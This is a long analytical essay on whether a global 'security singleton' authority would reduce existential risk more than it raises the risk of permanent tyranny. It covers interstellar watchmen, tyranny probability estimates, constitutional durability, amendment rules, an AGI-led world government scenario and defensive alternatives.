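Forethought proposes a watchman for every settled star system. Each would keep overwhelming power over its own system, monitor new industry and new AI there, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the watchman on board, so the rules would spread with the settlers. Forethought suggests delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules and until technology is nearly mature, so that the designers know which dangers to cover.

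The watchmen could receive amendments, but very slowly. If someone at one edge of the galaxy proposed a new rule, the proposal would take up to 100,000 years to reach every voter. The votes would take as long to return, and the result as long again to go out. Two regions might also adopt incompatible amendments and learn of the conflict only tens of thousands of years later. Warnings would be just as slow, so if a colony discovered a dangerous technology, others might discover it independently before the warning reached them. One speculative danger is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in its path and spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it.

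With so many colonies, each watchman would have to be extraordinarily reliable. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that settlement would create so many independent actors that, without very demanding governance, one of them would almost inevitably cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe. If 100 billion systems were settled and each watchman had a one in a billion chance of failing per century, about 100 would fail every century. For an even chance of no failure anywhere in a million years, each watchman's risk of failure would have to be about 7 in 10^16 per century. However, one failure would be fatal only if a single system could destroy the others, which physics may not allow.

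### United colonies or independent ones

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that colonies could keep the same goals without communicating. Each expedition would carry an exact copy of the goals and the means to preserve them. Colonies might develop different methods over millions of years, but they could also carry an agreed procedure for settling their differences if they met. This arrangement would resemble the moral code that Bostrom counts as a possible singleton, with many local enforcers and no central government.

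Hanson is much more doubtful that a central authority could control its colonies. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he argues that distant colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing it down greatly. Independent colonies could remove the centre's limits on population, competition and changing values, and one lasting failure of control could undo every success elsewhere. He therefore thinks a strong world government would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. One of his readers asked what kind of tyranny could prevent every escape for ever, when people still manage to leave North Korea.

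The disagreement is mainly about whether colonies would be copies of one reliable design or societies free to change. I find the first view convincing for a few machine-run colonies set up by an authority that already knows how to prevent drift, but much less so for ordinary settlers, who would have children, argue about their instructions and perhaps decide that people who died 50,000 years ago had no right to bind them. The watchmen might still enforce the old rules, but the colonists would then be ruled by force.

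Daniel Deudney, who favours mutual control of weapons on Earth, argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make civilization less safe. According to Ian Crawford's *Brightening the Skies*, Deudney's main fears include wars between worlds that could destroy civilization and the rise of totalitarian government on Earth and in space. In *Nautilus*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres draws on Deudney's work and on evolutionary biology to argue that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. A threat from the settlers themselves would undermine the usual argument for settlement, which is that a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on the others.

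Crawford takes the risks seriously but thinks suitable institutions could reduce them. This is more plausible within the solar system, where signals take minutes or hours, than between stars, where the distances make ordinary government impossible. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, finds Torres's picture of conflict in space largely flawed and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there. A security singleton could impose such a delay fairly easily, because it would already have much of the surveillance and force needed to stop launches.

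### Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the Sun

Ord estimates the natural existential risk to humanity at one in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding a natural existential catastrophe for a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an authority run by machines would be much safer. Large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not affect the machines, and future technology could probably detect and deflect most dangerous asteroids. An impact large enough to melt the Earth's surface could still destroy everything, but even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was far too small to do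 that.

The authority would also have to keep people alive through disasters, so it would need food stores and shelters as well as inspectors. If the population starved after an eruption, the machines would have failed to protect it, even if every copy of them survived and they kept their power.

A smaller disaster could cause a lapse in inspections. Suppose one disaster every 20,000 years stops inspections for 20 years, which would mean about fifty lapses in a million years. Given the 4.3 per cent chance of catastrophe calculated earlier for a lapse of this length, civilization would have only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving them all. This may be too pessimistic, because survivors of a global famine might be unable to build advanced weapons.

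The Sun sets a firmer limit, because as it grows brighter it will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. It is expected to swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. The dangers Stone lists for colonies around other stars include flares from a colony's own star and exploding stars that could damage several systems at once. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an authority concerned only with survival could settle a few systems within a few light years of each other, so that they could stay in touch. This would protect it from the death of the Sun, but the systems might be close enough for one stellar explosion to harm them all.

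The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to Bostrom's definition of a singleton because no agency could prevent the end of the universe or the exhaustion of usable energy. The objection is correct, but it hardly affects whether an authority could last for a million or even a billion years.

### Meeting another civilization

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider contact with aliens the outside event most likely to end an otherwise permanent order. An authority that dominated everyone on Earth might meet a civilization that was already stronger. Even meeting an equal would end its position as a singleton, because it would have a rival within reach. The two civilizations would then compete, and each might have to give up any protections that made it weaker than the other.

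Hanson expects rapidly expanding alien civilizations to meet ours in roughly a billion years, if we last that long. He reasons partly from how early humanity seems to have appeared in the history of the universe. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. Both estimates are based on very little evidence. If contact had a constant yearly chance and an average wait of a billion years, the chance of it happening within a million years would be only about 0.1 per cent. Alien contact is therefore a serious problem for an authority meant to last as long as the Earth, but negligible for almost any other.

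An authority that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it met aliens. Hanson thinks its leaders might ignore this, since independent colonies would threaten their control much sooner than aliens would.

### Staying or leaving

An authority that stays on Earth can communicate with everyone it governs in a fraction of a second, but it can protect them only until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Leaving Earth would remove that limit, but greater distances would slow communication and weaken central control.

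Over a million years, staying is clearly better. The Sun will hardly change in that time, and the authority would avoid having to govern colonies. It would still have to stop anyone from leaving without permission. For an even chance of preventing every escape for a billion years, it would need to keep the risk of an escape below about 7 in 100 million per century. That limit is a thousand times stricter than the one needed for an even chance of lasting a million years.

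The authority could also stay in the solar system for a long time before leaving. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a few million years would be more than enough to reach other solar systems, so the authority would not need to hurry. If it waited a hundred million years, it would have plenty of time to test watchmen in the solar system before sending any to the stars. But to keep that option open, it would have to preserve its ability to build starships, train people or machines to use them, and prevent any of them from leaving in the meantime.

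## Whether the authority would be a greater danger than the one it removes

A security singleton is worth creating only if the danger it removes is greater than the danger of living under it. Nobody has measured either danger. The published figures for lasting tyranny are opinions, and they describe slightly different events.

### Estimates of lasting tyranny

The best-known estimate comes from Caplan's 2008 chapter, in which he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government "will emerge during the next one thousand years" and then "last for a thousand years or more". This would include a regime that fell after 1,200 years, so the figure is not the chance of perpetual totalitarianism, though people sometimes quote it that way.

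80,000 Hours reproduces the conditions Caplan attached to his estimate. It drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and rises to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 3 per cent where parents can use it freely and 10 per cent where governments regulate it extensively.

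These figures imply that Caplan saw at most about a one in five chance of the world uniting, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5 per cent. They also make a united world 250 times as dangerous as a divided one. But unification may not cause all of that difference, because the 25 per cent includes cases where a totalitarian state unites the world by conquering every other country.

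Caplan thinks that unification may be "the greater threat", but he wrote in a post on Econlib (2008) that of all the catastrophes covered in the book his chapter appeared in, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone more worried about engineered pandemics could accept his 25 per cent estimate and still think that disunity was the greater threat.

80,000 Hours estimates the risk of an entrenched regime over roughly the next century at about 0.3 per cent. It multiplies three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible to entrench a regime, a 25 per cent chance that someone will try, and a 5 per cent chance that they will overcome their rivals and succeed. An older version of the page called the risk of perpetual totalitarianism "much lower" than Caplan's estimate.

 

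Part of the gap between the 80,000 Hours and Caplan estimates comes from the periods they cover, because ten centuries at 0.3 per cent each add up to about 3 per cent. 80,000 Hours also puts the chance of success at only 5 per cent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, but under a captured singleton there would be no rest of the world. If that raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, the risk would be about 3 per cent per century.

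Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over the next century includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Ord gives no separate figure for dystopia. According to Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Ord groups dystopias with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gives the whole group about a 1 in 50 chance. His figure for dystopia within that group must therefore be below 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for unaligned AI. Enforced dystopia, in which a regime controls people against their will, is only one of the three kinds he considers.

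Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird suspects that even this range is too narrow. Ord and Caplan also estimate the probability of different events. Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if the regime eventually falls. Caplan's estimate would include a thousand-year tyranny followed by a full recovery, which Ord would call a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe.

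### A worked comparison

Let p be the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, in a strong form where the usual result is extinction. Let B be the amount by which an authority would reduce the chance of extinction in a vulnerable world, and T the amount by which it would raise the chance of permanent tyranny. Finally, let L be how bad permanent tyranny is relative to extinction, so that L is 1 if they are equally bad. The authority does more good than harm if

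p × B > T × L.

Suppose a vulnerable world has an 80 per cent chance of extinction over the next thousand years without an authority and a 20 per cent chance with one, so B is 60 percentage points. Caplan's conditional estimates suggest a T of about 25 points, if one treats his thousand-year regimes as permanent and attributes the whole difference to unification. A more optimistic founder might put T at 5 points. The table gives the lowest value of p at which the authority is worth having.

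| How bad tyranny is relative to extinction (L) | If T is 25 points | If T is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 4% | 0.8% |
| Half as bad | 21% | 4% |
| Equally bad | 42% | 8% |
| Twice as bad | 83% | 17% |
| Three times as bad | Never worth having | 25% |

People who agree on every other input can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about L. Someone who thinks life under a tyrant is usually still worth living will choose a low value, while someone who imagines a regime that tortures people for a million years may choose a value far above 1.

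Whether the authority is worth having also depends on how much harm a black ball would do. Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, can fall well short of extinction. If devastation is a tenth as bad as extinction and T is 25 points, then even if the hypothesis is certainly true, the authority is worth having only if tyranny is less than about a quarter as bad as extinction.

This comparison leaves out the daily burden of surveillance and the benefits of fewer wars. It also covers only a thousand years, whereas in the earlier model of competing end states, tyranny became the more likely outcome as extinction became rarer.

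Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *Singleton* that a world government would reduce most large risks. He also argues that a stable tyrannical one would be an existential risk, because it would permanently limit humanity's potential. This second claim suggests an L near 1 for people who care mainly about the long-run future. Armstrong would accept any singleton at least as good as today's developed democracies.

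Armstrong is fairly hopeful about T. Based on an informal look at history, he doubts that governments naturally settle into dictatorship, and he thinks severe deterioration becomes unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. But his examples of regimes that improved include the Soviet Union and China, which had outside rivals, and he recognises that a singleton would have none.

### Hanson's doubts

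Hanson is sceptical about p. His 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* responds to people who thought that guns, germs and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb scored about the same per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

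This is reasonable evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a black ball, because "easy nukes" would appear as a sudden jump, with no sign in the earlier data. Nielsen's more recent view also conflicts with Hanson's on bioengineering, the technology that worries people most. Nielsen thinks it had plausibly given smaller actors world-changing destructive power by 2026.

Hanson also objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, which Bostrom omits because they are already well known. Hanson thinks anyone who looks for new advantages of governance should look equally hard for new drawbacks. He mentions the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law, and fears that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially poorly. If he is right, founders who designed an authority around "easy nukes" might get a smaller B and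 a larger T than they expected. Hanson would prioritize improving governance in general.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom considers a compromise in which governments build a surveillance system in advance but use little of it until a black ball appears. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future tyrant would only have to switch the system on. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined a law that put cameras in every home but let the police activate them only with a warrant. The police might obey that law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

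Bostrom thinks this risk might be worth taking. A careful project that began in calm times could even make totalitarianism less likely, by removing the need for a hasty one in a crisis. He expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

For example, suppose a system built calmly had a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a panic had a 30 per cent chance. Building it calmly would then reduce the risk of tyranny only if the chance of such a panic was above about 17 per cent. Below that, the standby system would increase the risk, and its supporters would have to justify it by the lives it might save.

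Bostrom does not claim that the advantages outweigh the drawbacks. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to read his paper as advocating a global surveillance state.

### Narrow mandates and independent keys

Armstrong warns against arguing about safeguards for their own sake, because showing that a transparent singleton is better than a secretive one does not show that either is worth creating. When p is 20 per cent, L is 1 and B is still 60 points, the authority is worth having if T is below 12 points. A safeguard that cut T from 25 points to 15 would not make the authority worth having, but one that cut it from 15 to 10 would. Armstrong's test applies to deciding whether to create an authority, but if one is going to arise anyway, every reduction in T is valuable.

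The most obvious safeguard is a narrow mandate. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority of people strongly oppose. A mandate limited to those acts would exclude much of what past tyrannies policed, but it would not protect a small religious sect that nearly everyone hated. Officials would also still have equipment capable of more than the mandate allows, and the FBI's record shows how an agency can widen its own mandate.

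Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as an answer to the problem of equipment. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information that a particular decision required. In the system of wearable cameras he imagines, software could blur faces and name tags until an investigation needed them. He sees no fundamental obstacle to a system that does its job well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

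False alarms could be a serious problem. If software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, a world of eight billion people would produce 80,000 false alarms a day. Nobody could consider that many requests carefully, so the keyholders would probably start approving them without checking them. They could instead delegate the decision to more software, but then whoever controlled that software would hold all the keys.

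Independent keys also do not stop officials from changing the definition of a suspicious act. If officials added printing leaflets to the list of weapon-making activities, the keyholders might follow every procedure and still help to arrest dissidents. The keyholders would therefore need a veto over changes to the list, but they could then also block the addition of a new weapon.

### How long constitutions last

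Founders would probably write such safeguards into a constitution. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) examined 792 constitutions from independent states since 1789, of which only 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and about 7 per cent lasted less than two years. Regional averages ranged from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years.

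Elkins and colleagues estimate that 19 per cent of constitutions survive for fifty years, while about 85 per cent of empires would last that long at the rate Ciliberti found. A world authority might therefore keep its name, staff and cameras through many changes to the rules that restrain it.

A new constitution doesn't always bring a new kind of government. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, most of them while its government remained authoritarian. New constitutions also keep some of what they replace. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a constitution and its successor, compared with 0.98 between a constitution before and after a year of amendments.

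They think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, especially in a crisis. If the constitution is flexible, the leader can change it instead of discarding it. In their model, a constitution that is fairly easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is fairly hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could review laws. Those ratified by the public lasted longer in democracies, but not in autocracies.

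The effect of flexibility is less reassuring than it looks. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run for office again, and the constitutions survived without their earlier limits on presidents' time in office. Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas also extended his time in office in 1937, by discarding the constitution altogether. The correlation can be 0.98 even when an amendment removes a term limit, since a term limit is a very small part of a constitution.

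Mexico's limit of one presidential term has lasted since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute largely to the constitution's enormous legitimacy. In their account, a constitution works by helping people agree on what counts as a violation. People are afraid to resist an overreaching leader alone, and a clear rule gives them a reason to act at the same time. A captured security singleton could use its surveillance to find and stop people planning to resist, so a rule as clear as Mexico's might be much less effective against it.

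### The trade-off between entrenchment and correction

Rules that make an authority hard to abuse also make it hard to correct. A ban on all amendments prevents any faction from legally expanding the authority's powers, but it also prevents anyone from legally fixing the founders' mistakes. Bolivia's 1828 constitution prohibited amendments for ten years, but Bolivians replaced it in 1831.

Suppose ten members vote on changes to the authority's constitution. Each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a genuine correction and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a well-disguised power grab. Each kind of change comes to a vote once a decade.

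| Votes required | Average wait for a correction | Chance of a power grab within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 10 years | Almost certain |
| 8 of 10 | 15 years | 71% |
| 10 of 10 | 93 years | 1% |

Requiring unanimity looks best for preventing tyranny, but a 93-year wait to correct a mistake could be fatal if the mistake was leaving a dangerous virus off the list of weapons. Over a million years, even a unanimity rule would almost certainly fail to stop a power grab, because there would be 100,000 attempts, each with about a 1 in 9,500 chance of success. One success might be enough, because the winners could abolish the voting procedure. This chance is also calculated as if the ten members voted independently, which they would not. A frightening attack could make all of them support emergency powers in the same week.

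Founders could require fewer votes to reduce the authority's powers than to expand them. This would make some abuses easier to reverse, but a faction could use the easier procedure to exempt its own laboratories from inspection. It can also be unclear whether a change reduces or expands the authority's powers. For example, a rule that only licensed inspectors may enter a laboratory reduces the authority's power over scientists, but increases the power of whoever issues the licences.

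Courts can also correct a constitution. Elkins and colleagues note that judges in the United States have adapted an old text that is very hard to amend. A world court could do the same without waiting for ten votes, but a faction could then change the constitution by choosing the judges.

### How the authority comes to power

How an authority is created could affect both who first rules it and what its rules are. Conquest is probably the worst beginning, because the conqueror would not need to accept safeguards. Armstrong thinks regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent transition. A treaty would let many governments demand safeguards, though each would also have a reason to demand a veto.

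Caplan's 25 per cent doesn't distinguish between these routes. If the chance of lasting totalitarianism were 60 per cent after conquest and 10 per cent after a treaty, and conquest accounted for 30 per cent of unifications, the overall chance would be 25 per cent. Founders who relied on that average would overestimate the danger of a treaty and underestimate that of conquest.

A world government could arise from a single AI project. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider a case in which the first project to build AGI quickly goes on to build superintelligence. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeyed, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. With a large enough technological lead, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building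 superintelligence. The board would then be, in effect, a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how likely this is, because it depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it continues and how far one project can get without outside help.

Such an authority would begin with rules its founders wrote for managing a research project. MacAskill and Hadshar say this possibility is a reason to prefer that governments lead the project rather than a company, since companies have no experience of governing political power. They also favour including several governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

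They would limit control to a coalition of democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a serious reason to be cautious about including everyone. But Elkins and colleagues find that public approval helps democratic constitutions last, and most of the world's people would have had no say in the authority's constitution.

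MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that excluded countries might steal the AI or attack the project. They suggest offering those countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. A security singleton could hardly give that assurance in full, because it would have to inspect every country's laboratories.

The coalition's internal diversity would be a useful safeguard only if its members could resist a captured centre. To do so, they would need some power of their own, such as control over part of the computing equipment or a share of the military. But a member strong enough to resist a captured authority might also be strong enough to resist a faithful one and build a forbidden weapon.

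Voting power would be another problem, because if each citizen had one vote, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore suggest fixed votes that initially give more weight to larger countries. They acknowledge that fixed votes could eventually become very disproportionate. In England, the almost deserted settlement of Old Sarum kept two seats in Parliament until 1832. Members of a world authority who gained from outdated weights would also have reason to oppose reform.

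MacAskill and Hadshar would address early mistakes by having the first agreement expire after a fixed number of years. The members would then have to negotiate another, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By that time, they could use advanced AI to help them design a better government.

If the authority would dissolve when those negotiations failed, members may accept almost any terms to prevent that. If it would continue under the old agreement, whoever benefits from that agreement has no reason to compromise. Founders could reduce both problems by making the inspections permanent and letting only the leaders' terms and emergency powers expire. But someone outside the leadership would have to command the inspectors while those powers were in dispute, which would bring back the guardianship dilemma.

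### Protection without a singleton

The comparison so far has left out a third option besides creating an authority and leaving the world as it is. The technologist Vitalik Buterin proposes "defensive accelerationism", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers. 80,000 Hours lists examples such as better protective equipment against disease, cybersecurity tools and encryption. If this worked, it would reduce the danger without creating an organisation that someone could capture.

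Defence would also weaken the case for a singleton. If it halved the danger in a vulnerable world, B would fall from 60 points to 30. With T at 25 points and tyranny as bad as extinction, the authority would then be worth having only if p were above 83 per cent, instead of 42 per cent.

80,000 Hours is unsure how well this approach would work, because many defensive tools can also help the wrong people. Criminals can use encryption to hide from the police, and a totalitarian state could use cybersecurity tools to stop other countries from disrupting dangerous AI development on its territory.

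Bostrom suggests several narrower measures for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms and make it easier for them to report misconduct. These measures would leave most people's lives unchanged, but he warns that they cover only some possible black balls and may work only for a time.

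Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes two further measures, one of which is for researchers to map how possible technologies depend on one another, so they can find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. This would help regulators act early, but a detailed map would also be useful to anyone looking for a weapon.

Ćirković also proposes opposing totalitarianism and helping people leave extremist movements, so that fewer people want to destroy civilization. He thinks totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would do so. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering under China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, an oppressive singleton would create some of the enemies it was supposed to stop.

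A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect might be small in an unguarded world. If halving the number of willing people would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling that number should not raise it much. But the effect would matter more once an authority existed. If its inspectors missed one attempt in a thousand, twice as many attempts would mean twice as many successful attacks.

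How far defence can replace a singleton depends on the weapon. Good air filters could protect people from many airborne pathogens, including some that nobody has designed yet, but they would not stop an "easy nuke".
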